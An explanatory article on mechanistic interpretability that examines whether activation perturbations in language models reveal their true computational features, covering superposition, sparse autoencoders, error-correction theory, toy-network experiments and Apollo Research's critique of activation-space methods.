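# Do activation perturbations recover a language model's true features?

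## What a true feature is and how a perturbation could reveal one

Activation perturbation is a method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. A researcher alters a language model's activations, the numbers it produces partway through its computation, then lets it finish and measures how much the output changes. Alterations of the same size can have very different effects depending on their direction. Some researchers think these differences could show which internal quantities the model computes with, its "true features". Others expect the method to yield useful information without identifying those features, and doubt that the features exist in the activations being altered.

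### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because it takes little compute to study, the list has 768 entries. The list is also a vector, an arrow in 768-dimensional space with a length (its norm) and a direction, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from this geometric picture.

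Each token has a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds its output to. In his notes on the LessWrong forum, *StefanHex's Shortform*, Stefan Heimersheim compares it to a shared memory, where later layers can read what earlier ones wrote. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A change to the residual stream at layer 2 can therefore affect every later layer and the final probabilities.

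How would a concept such as "French" or "past tense" show up in a list of 768 numbers? The usual assumption, which Anthropic's interpretability team sets out in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, is that features correspond to directions. Each feature i has its own direction fᵢ, and an activation a is a weighted sum of them:

a = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + α₃f₃ + …

The weight αᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes two versions of the assumption. The weak version is that some or many of a model's features take this form, and the strong version is that all or nearly all do. The essay treats the weak version as well supported and the strong version as much more speculative. A method that looks only for directions can find all of a model's features only if something close to the strong version is true.

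The sum can contain more features than the space has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, and representing features with these is called superposition. The drawback is interference, a false signal that one feature produces in the measurement of another. For example, suppose three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane. A later layer can measure feature 1 by taking the dot product of the activation with f₁ (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results). If only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, the dot product is −0.5 when it should be 0.

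Interference is much milder in high dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036, and k active features of strength 1 together add noise of about √(k/768) to the measurement of any other feature. Heimersheim roughly estimates that GPT-2 has 30 to 100 features active at a time, which would make the noise 0.2 to 0.36 times as large as a real signal. With ten thousand features active at once, the noise would be 3.6 times as large, and the signal would be lost. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one token.

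Heimersheim distinguishes storing features in this way from computing with them. His example of computing with them is factual recall. GPT-2 has many facts about people called Michael, so to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" it has to combine Michael AND Jordan AND sport into basketball. It holds more such facts than it has neurons, the simple units that supply a layer's nonlinear steps. Computation in superposition means computing more functions than there are neurons, with both inputs and results in superposition. In theory, it requires error correction, some mechanism by which later layers remove interference and keep real signals. This requirement is the main theoretical reason to expect a perturbation along a feature to behave differently from other perturbations.

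The standard tool for finding feature directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on a large sample of a model's activations. Its first half turns an activation a into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero. Its second half rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its entry zᵢ. A common form of the training objective is to minimise

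‖a − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. An entry together with its direction is a latent, and the whole set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the passages on which its value is highest, and often these have an obvious theme. But the objective refers only to the activations. What the later layers do with them appears nowhere in it.

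### Features of the model and features of the activations

Because of that omission, an SAE could succeed completely at its task and still return the wrong units. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the statistical structure of a layer's activations, from features of the model, which are the units the model's own computations use. The two sets may coincide, but they are not guaranteed to.

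Heimersheim (2024), in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, proposed that a true feature should be a property of the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produces, and that someone should be able to recognise it without access to the full dataset. Toy models of superposition, which are tiny networks that researchers train to compress a known list of features into a few dimensions, meet this standard because their weights visibly line up with the feature directions. For a large model, he suggested a blind test in which a judge receives five real SAE features and five invented ones with similar properties, and tries to tell which are which. The judge may use an individual prompt but may not use a dataset.

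Heimersheim's example of a feature that ought to fail involves a model trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, with Wikipedia removed. A researcher then trains an SAE on the model's activations, using text that includes Wikipedia. He expects the SAE to find Wikipedia latents, perhaps one for the citation syntax and one for the encyclopedia's objective tone, because they help compress the activations that Wikipedia pages produce. But the model was never trained on Wikipedia and has no direction reserved for it, so these latents describe a real regularity in the activations without corresponding to a unit in the model.

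In a second example, which matters more in practice, an SAE trained on a model playing the board game Risk and the computer game Civilization might find a latent for strategic deception even though the model has no such feature. The model's deceptive moves would instead come from a broader feature for power dynamics, whose deceptive instances in those two games happen to lie close together. Anyone who used the latent to detect deception would miss deception that came from the broader feature in other settings.

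Heimersheim objects when an SAE produces a feature only because a concept is common in its training text. Training the SAE on the same text as the model would not fully solve this, since a common concept is likely, but not certain, to be one that the model uses. He does not object when an SAE misses a feature whose concept was absent from its training text, because the feature still exists. He also describes a more modest view, that SAE latents are just a handy way to describe activations and steer a model's output. Anyone who holds that view can ignore the criterion, which matters for the stronger claim that a model processes the world in certain units and that an SAE shows those units.

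### One experiment, step by step

A perturbation experiment suits this criterion because it needs only a prompt once the researcher has a direction to test. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) gives a detailed procedure and applies it to six openly available models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

To get an activation to perturb, they run the model on a five-token snippet of ordinary web text and take the residual stream at the last token, by default at layer 2. Perturbing this early leaves many later layers for the change to affect.

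Next comes a direction. Three kinds are candidates for true features:

- A contrastive direction comes from at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The researchers average the activations on each side and subtract one average from the other, so that what the two sides share cancels.
- An SAE direction is the direction of one latent. They took the 33 most active latents of an SAE with about 16,000, for Gemma-2-9B only.
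- A MELBO direction is the product of a search, without any labels, for the perturbation that moves a later layer furthest.

Three more kinds of direction serve as controls. Random directions are equally likely to point anywhere. PCA directions come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a sample of activations (here 10,000) varies most. The most demanding control is the random-difference direction, an average of 30 differences between activations from unrelated snippets. Like a contrastive direction, it has the overall statistics of real activations, but the pairs used to compute it share no concept. Two years earlier, in 2024, Heimersheim had used a similar direction, the difference between two unrelated activations, as a candidate "poor man's" feature, reasoning that it should contain at least some real features.

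The simplest way to apply the perturbation is to add a multiple of the direction d, scaled to length 1:

a′ = a + εd

Here ε is the size of the push. For a sense of scale, in the GPT-2 experiments of 2024 that the *Interim research report* describes, two activations typically lay about 50 apart. Addition has a drawback: it usually changes the activation's length as well as its direction, and the model may be reacting to either. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore rotate the activation towards d and hold its norm constant:

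a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖

In this formula, α is the angle of rotation and d⊥ = d − (d·a / ‖a‖²) a is the part of d perpendicular to a. The two terms on the right are perpendicular, with lengths ‖a‖cos(α) and ‖a‖sin(α), so by Pythagoras the result has length ‖a‖ at every angle. A rotation of 0 degrees leaves a unchanged, and a rotation of 90 degrees makes the result perpendicular to a.

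The researchers then put the altered vector back in place of the original, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the outcome with an undisturbed run. One measure of the difference is the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two residual streams at a late layer. If h is the late activation in the undisturbed run and h′ the one after the perturbation, it is

L2 = √( Σ (h′ᵢ − hᵢ)² )

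The main experiments use this measure at the second-to-last layer. The other common choice, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the model's final predictions. With P(t) for the probability of token t in the undisturbed run and Q(t) for its probability after the perturbation,

KL = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )

summed over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the predictions are identical. If a perturbation turns a 90–10 split between two tokens into an even split, the divergence is about 0.37 (in natural logarithms). The two measures can disagree, because L2 distance registers any movement inside the model, including movement that makes no difference to the next token.

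A single run gives little information, so the researchers repeat the procedure over a range of angles and with 30 different snippets, and take the median response at each angle. This produces a curve for each direction, which typically stays low at small angles and then climbs. Researchers call the low stretch an activation plateau. They summarize each curve by the angle at which it crosses a fixed threshold. If a candidate direction crosses the threshold at a smaller angle than the controls do, the model is more sensitive to that direction, and researchers say that the model "privileges" it.

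### The exchange of July 2026

Heimersheim argued for this programme in a July 2026 post on his LessWrong shortform. He said interpretability should look for true features in the sense of computational units, the abstractions that a model uses. He considered perturbations promising because they are nearly data-free. The goal is to learn which features the model has acquired rather than which ones are in the data, and a perturbation experiment directly tests whether the model privileges a given direction. He called his work with Ferreira da Silva a proof of concept and acknowledged that a brute-force search for the directions that score highest on their measure finds pathological ones.

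One respondent instead recommended training models with so few internal connections that common concepts have to be represented in a few places. Heimersheim likes such models but sees perturbation as a possible shortcut, since listing the features active at a given moment may be easier than understanding the circuits that connect them. He wrote that if theory gave good reason to trust that these features are the right units and that the list is complete, the result would be close enough to mind-reading to give substantial confidence that a model is aligned.

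A commenter whom he addresses as Daniel pushed back. Based on how earlier interpretability work has turned out, Daniel expects perturbations to carry useful signal about the model but not to map one-to-one onto its true features, and thinks it will be hard to say anything more precise. Experiments can provide evidence for or against this prediction. Candidate directions might outperform every control and still not be the model's units, for instance if several incompatible sets of directions passed the same test.

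Daniel also suggested that true features may not exist in activation space at all, or may take a very pathological form there, and linked to the Apollo Research post in support. If so, measuring directions at a single layer more accurately will not help, because the features would be spread over several layers or would show only in the weights. Heimersheim replied that the post's arguments apply mostly to methods that depend on a dataset.

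Daniel also questioned whether a finished model has clean features. Training may stop before a network reaches the ideal features that theory may describe, and some of the network's structure may be spurious or left over from earlier stages. A network with random weights is the extreme case. Daniel would prefer that researchers trace how structure develops during training. Heimersheim agreed that no network will be clean, but wrote that nobody knows yet whether this is harmless or a major obstacle.

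## Why a model might respond more strongly to its own features

A layer that computes more functions than it has neurons makes small errors in all of them, and a later step has to remove those errors. That step should also cancel a perturbation in a random direction but let through one along a real feature, which is why some researchers expect perturbations to reveal features. Theorists have shown how such layers could work, but it is much less clear whether training produces them.

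### Computing ANDs with shared neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a task they call universal AND. The input is a list of m features, each either active (1) or inactive (0), with only a few active at once. For every pair of features, the layer must output 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. Its neurons are ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and zero if it is not. The obvious design uses one neuron for each pair, because

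ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

equals 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 in every other case. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so this design needs 499,500 neurons.

The more efficient design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1. A neuron fires whenever at least two of its features are active. To read off "a AND b", one averages the neurons that connect to both a and b.

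Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each connects to any given feature with probability 1 in 10. About 100 neurons then connect to both a and b. When only a and b are active, all 100 output 1, so their average output is 1. Now suppose only a and an unrelated feature c are active. About 10 of the 100 neurons also connect to c, and they fire because two of their inputs are on. The average is then 0.1, when it should be 0 because b is inactive. This error is called interference, and it stays small only because few features are active at once. Tolerating it lets 10,000 neurons approximate nearly half a million functions.

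Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons this takes grows only as a power of log m, or roughly as √m if the inputs are also in superposition, as they would be in the middle of a language model. These results describe very large networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the bound contains the logarithm to the eighth power, which is about 25 billion for a million features. The construction shows that the trick is possible, but is little help in estimating how many neurons a real model would need.

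### Why the errors have to go

An error of 0.1 is harmless if no layer follows. In a deep network, though, the next layer takes the error as input and adds its own interference, and Hänni and colleagues note that the error can grow exponentially in a plain stack of such layers.

An example shows how quickly this can go wrong. Take an activation with 4,096 dimensions and a million features with random directions of length 1, of which 100 are active at strength 1. Two such directions overlap by about 1/√4096 = 1/64, so when a later layer measures an inactive feature, the noise has a standard deviation of

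√(100/4096) = 10/64 ≈ 0.16

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) proves that for Gaussian random directions, this noise is exactly normal given the activation's length. If the layer counts a feature as active whenever its measurement exceeds 0.5, an inactive feature fires by mistake only when its noise is more than 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The probability of that is about 0.0007, so with a million features, roughly 700 fire falsely, compared with 100 that are really active.

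If the next layer treats all 800 as real, the noise rises to √(800/4096) ≈ 0.44, and about 130,000 features fire falsely at the next measurement. With only the 100 real features active, raising the threshold to 0.74 reduces the expected number of false firings to about one, but noise also pushes about 5 of the real features below the threshold. Reducing the number of active features helps more. With 45 active and the threshold back at 0.5, there is again about one false firing on average.

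Could training arrange the directions more cleverly, so that they overlap less? Hardly. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a lower bound on the mean squared interference between F features in d dimensions, which holds for any linear readout that gives each feature a reading of 1 on itself:

(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the minimum root-mean-square interference between features under a linear readout is 0.0156, which random directions already achieve. The 40 matrices of feature directions taken from published SAEs and models all had somewhat more interference than random ones. No linear readout can remove this interference, so removing it requires a nonlinear operation.

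Hänni and colleagues supply a layer for this purpose. It takes a noisy encoding of a set of binary features and returns an encoding of the same features with much less interference. The underlying operation is rounding. For a single feature with measurement x, the function

2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75)

returns 0 for anything below 0.25 and 1 for anything above 0.75, so moderate noise disappears. Rounding a million features one by one would take two million neurons, however, so the correction layer has to share neurons between features too, which it does with a random code. By alternating AND layers with correction layers, a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit with about d^1.5 gates per layer (ignoring logarithms), even a very deep one. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for deep circuits as a proof sketch.

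### What error correction does to a push

In the example, a perturbation of length 1 along the direction of an inactive feature raises that feature's measurement by 1, to about the level it would have if the text contained the feature. Error correction has to preserve signals of this size, since otherwise it would also delete features that the text does contain. So the perturbation survives, and the later layers compute with it.

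A push of length 1 in a random direction changes each feature's measurement by about 1/64, or 0.016. This is a tenth of the existing noise, so it raises the total only from 0.156 to 0.157. Any mechanism that filters out the existing interference will filter out this addition too.

The difference between pushes along a feature and pushes in a random direction remains large as the pushes grow. A push of length 0.5 along a feature is enough to reach the threshold. Among a million features, the best match for a given random direction has an overlap of only about 0.076 with it. A random push would therefore need a length between 6 and 7, more than half the length of the whole activation (about 10), to raise even that feature to 0.5 by itself.

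The resulting prediction, called feature-specific error correction, is that later layers suppress random pushes but not pushes along features, unless the feature push is small. A push of 0.2 along a feature is no bigger than ordinary interference, and the correction should remove it like any other noise. So both kinds of push should have an activation plateau, but the plateau should end at a smaller push for the feature. It therefore makes sense to compare the sizes at which different directions cross a fixed threshold of response, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do.

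If features are strictly binary, a push that raises an active feature from 1 to 2 does nothing, because the model rounds it back to 1. Only a push that switches a feature on or off should matter, so a true feature could look inert on a prompt where it is already present.

Hänni and colleagues derived a looser version of the prediction. They expected a network with error correction to respond nonlinearly to small changes along specific directions, and they counted the plateaus around GPT-2 small's activations as weak evidence of error correction. The evidence is weak because a network can be robust to small changes for other reasons. The contrast between responses along features and along other directions distinguishes error correction from plain robustness. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured this contrast with a fitted exponent, p.

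They also prove that a suitable linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs to a wide enough untrained layer with random weights. A probe (a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations) may therefore find a concept that the model never uses. This is a reason to perturb activations instead of just reading concepts off them, because a perturbation at least measures what the later layers do with a direction.

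### How much fits into a layer

Error correction matters most if a model represents so many features that it cannot work without error correction. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that, for a broad class of tasks that includes pairwise ANDs, computing m′ features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. This limits how many features a model of a given size could compute.

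When the network must never make an error, the proof is a counting argument. Each choice of which m′ ANDs to compute needs its own setting of the parameters, and there are so many choices that the parameters must hold at least about m′ log m′ bits to distinguish them. A layer of n neurons has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least about m′ log m′. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make some errors.

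The bound implies that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Storing m′ features without computing them can take far fewer neurons, as few as log m′. Adler and Shavit also give an explicit construction that comes close to the limit, using about √m′ · log m′ neurons to compute m′ features. It recovers the exact 0s and 1s at each stage, so layers can be stacked without errors building up.

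For 4,096 neurons, n²/log n is between one and two million, ignoring the unknown constant. The d^1.5 of Hänni's deep networks is 262,144, ignoring logarithmic factors. A model with a million features would fall between the two. Borobia and colleagues explain that the results do not contradict each other because Hänni's scheme requires a linear readout that recovers every feature's value with a small error, and the lower bound on interference limits how small that error can be. Adler and Shavit's scheme tolerates more interference because each measurement only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold.

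The first version of Borobia and colleagues' paper left open whether a robust nonlinear reset could take a deep network beyond Hänni's scheme, and the current version's bound still applies only to linear readouts. Adler and Shavit's construction does not settle the question for language models because it assumes that only a small, fixed number of features are active. Allowing v active features multiplies the resources required by roughly v·2^v·log m, which is impractical for v = 100. Li and colleagues let the number of active features grow and calculate how wide an activation must be for a single layer of thresholds to compute every pairwise AND correctly. Their formulas, which are exact only in the limit of large networks, give 20,000 to 30,000 dimensions for a million features with 100 active. So the theory does not yet establish that a model of realistic width could remove the errors its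 own computation introduces at the load in the example.

### Do trained networks do this?

In all of these designs, the weights are chosen by hand or at random. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues instead trained a small network on a task meant to reward computation in superposition, and it appeared to learn to do this. The network had 50 ReLU neurons and had to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A network that gave one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.083 per active input. Theirs reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, which suggested that it was computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

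Later that year Jai Bhagat, Heimersheim and others found a different explanation, which they set out in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The network had a residual connection, and it received its inputs along random directions that overlapped slightly. Together these turned the task into fitting

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix that mixes a little of every input into every output. Nobody had intended that second term, and the network's advantage came from fitting it. As they increased the size of M from zero, the advantage grew at first, peaked, and then shrank again. With M removed it vanished, even when they took a network that had trained with M and continued its training without it. Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single training runs, but the disappearance at M = 0 is hard to explain if the network had learned to compute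 in superposition.

In July 2026 Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and changed the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. With the usual squared error (L2), the network still handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error (L4), it handled all 100 about equally well. The L4 loss strongly favours many small errors over a few large ones, and superposition produces many small errors. For example, one error of 1 adds 1 to either loss, while ten errors of 0.3 add 0.9 to the L2 loss but only 0.08 to the L4 loss. Every other exponent they tried above 2 had the same effect.

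The researchers also worked out how the network does this, according to Shi and colleagues. Each input activates a set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activity onto another input's neurons, the output switched to the other input in every pair they tested. Given the sets, a description with just three numbers came within a factor of 1.13 of the trained network's loss, while the baselines without superposition were 26 to 28 times worse. This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition and that the solution resembles the random sparse codes of Hänni and colleagues.

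Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and saw the same split between losses. In their widest networks, with 400 neurons and 800 features, they calculated how many features can be active before a linear rule fails to detect the worst-placed one. The rule failed as soon as a second feature was active in networks trained with L2, but worked with up to 10 in those trained with L4. It also worked with up to 8 when the directions were random and untrained, so L4 training improved on chance by much less than it improved on L2.

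None of this shows error correction. The L4 network has a single layer, so no later layer can correct its errors, and it reduces the effect of interference partly by shrinking its outputs to about 0.81 times their correct size. Language models also aren't trained on either of these losses. They minimise cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the correct next token. Evidence that the prediction holds in real models therefore has to come from perturbing them.

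### Three assumptions about features

Both the prediction and superposition require features to be sparse. Hänni and colleagues assume sparsity but say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of real features are sparse.

This explanation also assumes that features are linear, meaning that each has its own direction. If a model represents a quantity along a curve, no single direction corresponds to that quantity, and moving an activation in a straight line may produce one that never occurs when the model runs normally.

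The most doubtful assumption is that features are nearly binary. Rounding works because only 0 and 1 are legitimate values, so anything in between must be noise. But a feature might represent how formal a text is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0.2 might then mean "slightly formal" or be interference, and a correction step that erased the interference would also erase the information. A model could still protect such a feature by keeping overlapping features from being active together, but small perturbations would no longer be rounded away, so the argument would no longer predict a sharp contrast between that feature and a random direction. Hänni and colleagues treat only binary features and list continuous ones as future work. If many of a language model's features are continuous, a perturbation test built on this theory could miss them even if it works perfectly on the rest.

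## Arguments that activations alone cannot identify the model's features

The SAE training objective leaves out the later layers, where any error correction would happen. In January 2025, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research argued in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that this omission is likely to lead researchers to the wrong units.

Chughtai and Bushnaq criticize any method that explains a layer's inputs and outputs in isolation, including SAEs, PCA and the reading of individual neurons. They give rough definitions of two kinds of feature. Features of the activations are the pieces that describe a layer's activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the pieces that give the simplest graph of the whole network, where each node is a feature and an edge connects two features if one helps to compute the other. The two definitions can pick different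 pieces, and Chughtai and Bushnaq give four examples in which they do.

### Structure in the data that the model ignores

Suppose a small model takes two numbers, x and y, and computes a function of them, such as 3x + 2y. In all the data, the pair (x, y) falls on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two inputs as unrelated. Its activations still trace out the curve because they are transformed copies of the inputs, so a researcher who studies them may conclude that the model uses the curve in its computation.

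Chughtai and Bushnaq expect the same in language models. Text reflects more regularities in the world than a model of limited size can learn to use, and the unused ones still end up in the activations. Explaining everything about the activations could therefore be harder than explaining everything the model does.

A network with random weights is an extreme case because it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model write an explanation of each. They scored each explanation by how well the language model could use it to tell passages with the right tokens highlighted from passages with the wrong ones highlighted.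 In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The scores fell to about chance when they replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise at every occurrence, so the method doesn't give high scores to just anything.

The latents themselves did differ between the random and trained networks. In the random networks, they tended to respond to one token or a handful, at every depth. In the trained model, they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the SAE were picking up something the model had learned. The result therefore shows that latents can get a good average score for readability without any learned computation, not that SAEs find only structure in the data.

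One commenter on the Apollo post replied that researchers can often check which kind of structure they have found. If they change a supposed feature during a run and the output doesn't change as expected, the model probably isn't using it. They can also run controls, such as training a probe on shuffled labels or an SAE on random sequences of tokens. Anything they still find in these controls cannot be something the model learned about language.

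Later work supports the case for intervening. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) compared automated descriptions of features with the effects of steering with them, and often found a mismatch. One layer had five features with coffee-related descriptions, and it was unclear how their functions differed.

The commenter also cautioned that the best direction for detecting a feature is generally not the best one to push along. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the activation with (1, −0.75) measures the strength of the first feature without picking up the second. But adding (1, −0.75) to the activation raises the first feature by 1.56 and lowers the second by 0.94, whereas adding (1, 0) changes only the first. A perturbation test that uses a probe's direction may therefore be testing a blend of features.

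An intervention can also produce a false positive, because changing something the model has not learned can change something it has learned. In the model that computes 3x + 2y, suppose the curve runs at 45 degrees at some point. A step of length 1 in that direction changes the output by 5/√2, or about 3.54, and the largest change any step of that length can produce is √13, or about 3.61. The curve's direction therefore looks very important, even though the model doesn't use the curve.

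Another commenter thought that steering along a feature, or removing it, was more or less enough to tell whether the model uses it. The reply was that nobody knows in advance what behaviour the right feature should produce, and that a direction close to a true feature would be hard to distinguish from it. On this view, interventions give some evidence that a direction matters causally, but showing this is a less ambitious goal than finding the model's own units.

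### The right structure in the wrong pieces

A model may use the structure that a researcher finds but divide it differently than the researcher does. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents can approximate the curve well by giving each latent a tiny segment. But the model might use 100 directions that divide most of the curve more coarsely and a few crucial stretches much more finely.

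They found latents of this kind in GPT-2 small, where an SAE trained on the input to the first layer divides up the curve that encodes each token's position in the text. To see how badly these pieces can mismatch the model's own units, suppose there are 1,000 positions and 500 latents that each cover two, while the model treats each of the first 50 positions separately and groups the other 950 into 50 blocks of 19. Near the start of the text, each latent then merges two of the model's units, while further on, each unit takes nine or ten latents to cover. A larger dictionary would make the later mismatch worse, because the SAE has no information about where the model needs precision.

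In the next example the activations represent four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers use colour and shape independently, so the model's features are blue, red, square and circle. An SAE with four latents will instead learn one latent for each kind of object.

The SAE objective favours latents for compounds, such as red squares, over latents for the true features. Suppose the four true features, two colours and two shapes, have perpendicular directions of length 1, so that a red square is the sum of the red and square directions. With latents for colours and shapes, the SAE represents a red square using two latents, each at strength 1, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. With a latent for red squares, it uses one latent at strength √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries have four latents and reconstruct every object perfectly,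 so the compound dictionary has the lower loss for any positive λ.

SAEs don't always learn compounds. Chughtai and Bushnaq point out in the comments that when several features are active in each group, representing them separately is sparser. With five active in each group, an SAE needs 10 active latents for the separate features or 25 for the compounds. But sparsity still determines which the SAE learns, and the model might be using the compounds because they suit its later computations. The activations of one layer cannot show which the model uses.

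The activations visibly split into colour and shape, since red square plus blue circle equals blue square plus red circle. One commenter thought a researcher could simply notice this split. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the pattern shows only that the structure is there, not whether the model uses it.

A commenter raised a different objection, that compound features may be good enough. It is useful to know that a model represents red and square, the commenter argued, even if the SAE has combined them into one feature. Researchers can still find the effect of red on a later feature by looking at the effects of red squares and red circles. The commenter also called it moot whether the model uses "red square" or "red" and "square", because the model has its own language and researchers are only translating it.

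Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that this defence would also justify reading the raw neurons. The neurons describe the activations perfectly, which SAEs do not, and every feature is some combination of them. One could in principle work out the model's features from the neurons by studying what the later layers do, but they thought finding those features was the whole purpose of a decomposition. The commenter replied that knowing which human concepts a model represents, without knowing how it organises them, is very different from not knowing the concepts at all.

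Both positions are reasonable, but for different uses. Compounds can summarize familiar text well, but they are riskier for monitoring. A detector for red things built from the latents for red squares and red circles would have no latent for a red triangle, while a detector based on the model's own direction for red would catch it. The deception latent in Heimersheim's example fails in the same way, because it works only in the two games it came from.

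### Directions that nothing reads

The remaining example concerns the inside of a layer. Ten ReLU neurons receive a number x, and each computes ReLU(ax + b) with its own a and b. The output is a weighted sum of the ten results,

y = w · h

where h is the list of ten neuron activations and w is the list of output weights. Training has made y a good approximation of x². The ten-dimensional space of activations has one direction that matters, w, and nine perpendicular ones that have no effect on the output. Nothing about the activations themselves marks w as special. An SAE or PCA will return several directions, and probably none of them will be w.

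A commenter who tried this found that PCA returned two dominant directions. Another explained that, in neurons without biases, all positive inputs produce activations along one line and all negative inputs along another. The two PCA directions span roughly the same plane as those lines. PCA correctly describes how the activations vary, but this does not identify what the output depends on.

The same commenter noted that w is easy to recover with gradients. The gradient of the output y with respect to the activations measures how much y changes when each neuron's activation changes slightly, and here it equals w for every input. Chughtai and Bushnaq don't dispute that such methods can help. But the gradient depends on the rest of the network, and they argue that anyone who needs information about the model's computations to find its features has more or less conceded that studying a layer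 in isolation doesn't work.

Apollo Research had already tried to combine the two kinds of information in *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024). The method first runs PCA on each layer and discards directions along which the activations hardly vary. It then computes the gradients of the next layer's features over a dataset, discards directions with no influence on that layer, and rotates the rest to line up with the strongest influences. In a small transformer trained on modular addition and in an image classifier, the method isolated more of the features relevant to the computation than PCA did. In GPT-2 small and another small language model, its features were no easier to interpret than PCA's, and the connections between them remained fairly dense.

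That failure shows that adding information from later layers isn't sufficient by itself, as the Apollo post also acknowledges. Gradients could still be useful for language models, because the method that failed assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, an assumption that superposition would break.

In the ten-neuron example, the direction that the output weights read is easy to see. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore describe a harder version, in which a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions of sparse inputs and writes the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Each function uses ten neurons, so each neuron helps compute 20 functions on average. Every function occupies a ten-dimensional subspace in which perhaps only one direction matters, and these subspaces overlap.

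An SAE trained on the neurons would split each subspace into directions that almost certainly miss the important one. The results might still look convincing because the latents cluster around the subspaces, so the passages that activate each latent would seem to relate to some task. But the passages wouldn't quite make sense, and the latents would appear to interact with the next layer in very complicated ways.

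One commenter was less worried, because the extra latents would still be active on the inputs for which the model needs x², and researchers could look for x² itself further downstream. The commenter worried that such fragments might swamp an SAE's dictionary, but tentatively thought that existing results didn't show this happening. A constructed example can't establish how common unread directions are in real models.

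### How far the argument goes

In another exchange in the comments, participants distinguished several views that the examples might support. The mildest is that sensible assumptions such as sparsity are mostly sufficient to identify the model's features, and later layers are needed only for unusual cases. A stronger view is that many incompatible decompositions look equally plausible until one sees how the model uses the activations. Even if that is true, the decompositions might be simple rearrangements of one another, so finding any of them would be progress. The strongest view is that any decomposition of a layer in isolation will be misleading.

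The commenter thought the post contained no conclusive argument against starting with single layers. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed, and said this was why they hadn't titled the post "Activation space interpretability is doomed".

The examples prove only that two models can produce exactly the same activations at a layer and use them differently afterwards, so no method that uses only those activations can correctly identify the features of both. They can't show how often this happens in trained models, or how large the resulting errors are.

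Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest three ways to supply the missing information. Researchers could make better guesses about how models structure their computations, decompose several layers together, or work with the weights. The guesses, however, would probably have to come from the same decompositions that are in doubt. Some newer methods combine these ideas. For example, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes parts of the weights by the activation features they read and write.

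### Does the argument apply to perturbation tests?

A perturbation test changes the activations of one layer, but its result depends on every later layer, so it falls outside the post's definition of its target. In July 2026, Heimersheim replied to Daniel that the post mostly counts against dataset-based methods. He was taking up a point from another commenter, who thought a nearly data-free approach could avoid the problems with curves and coloured shapes but was unsure about the x² example.

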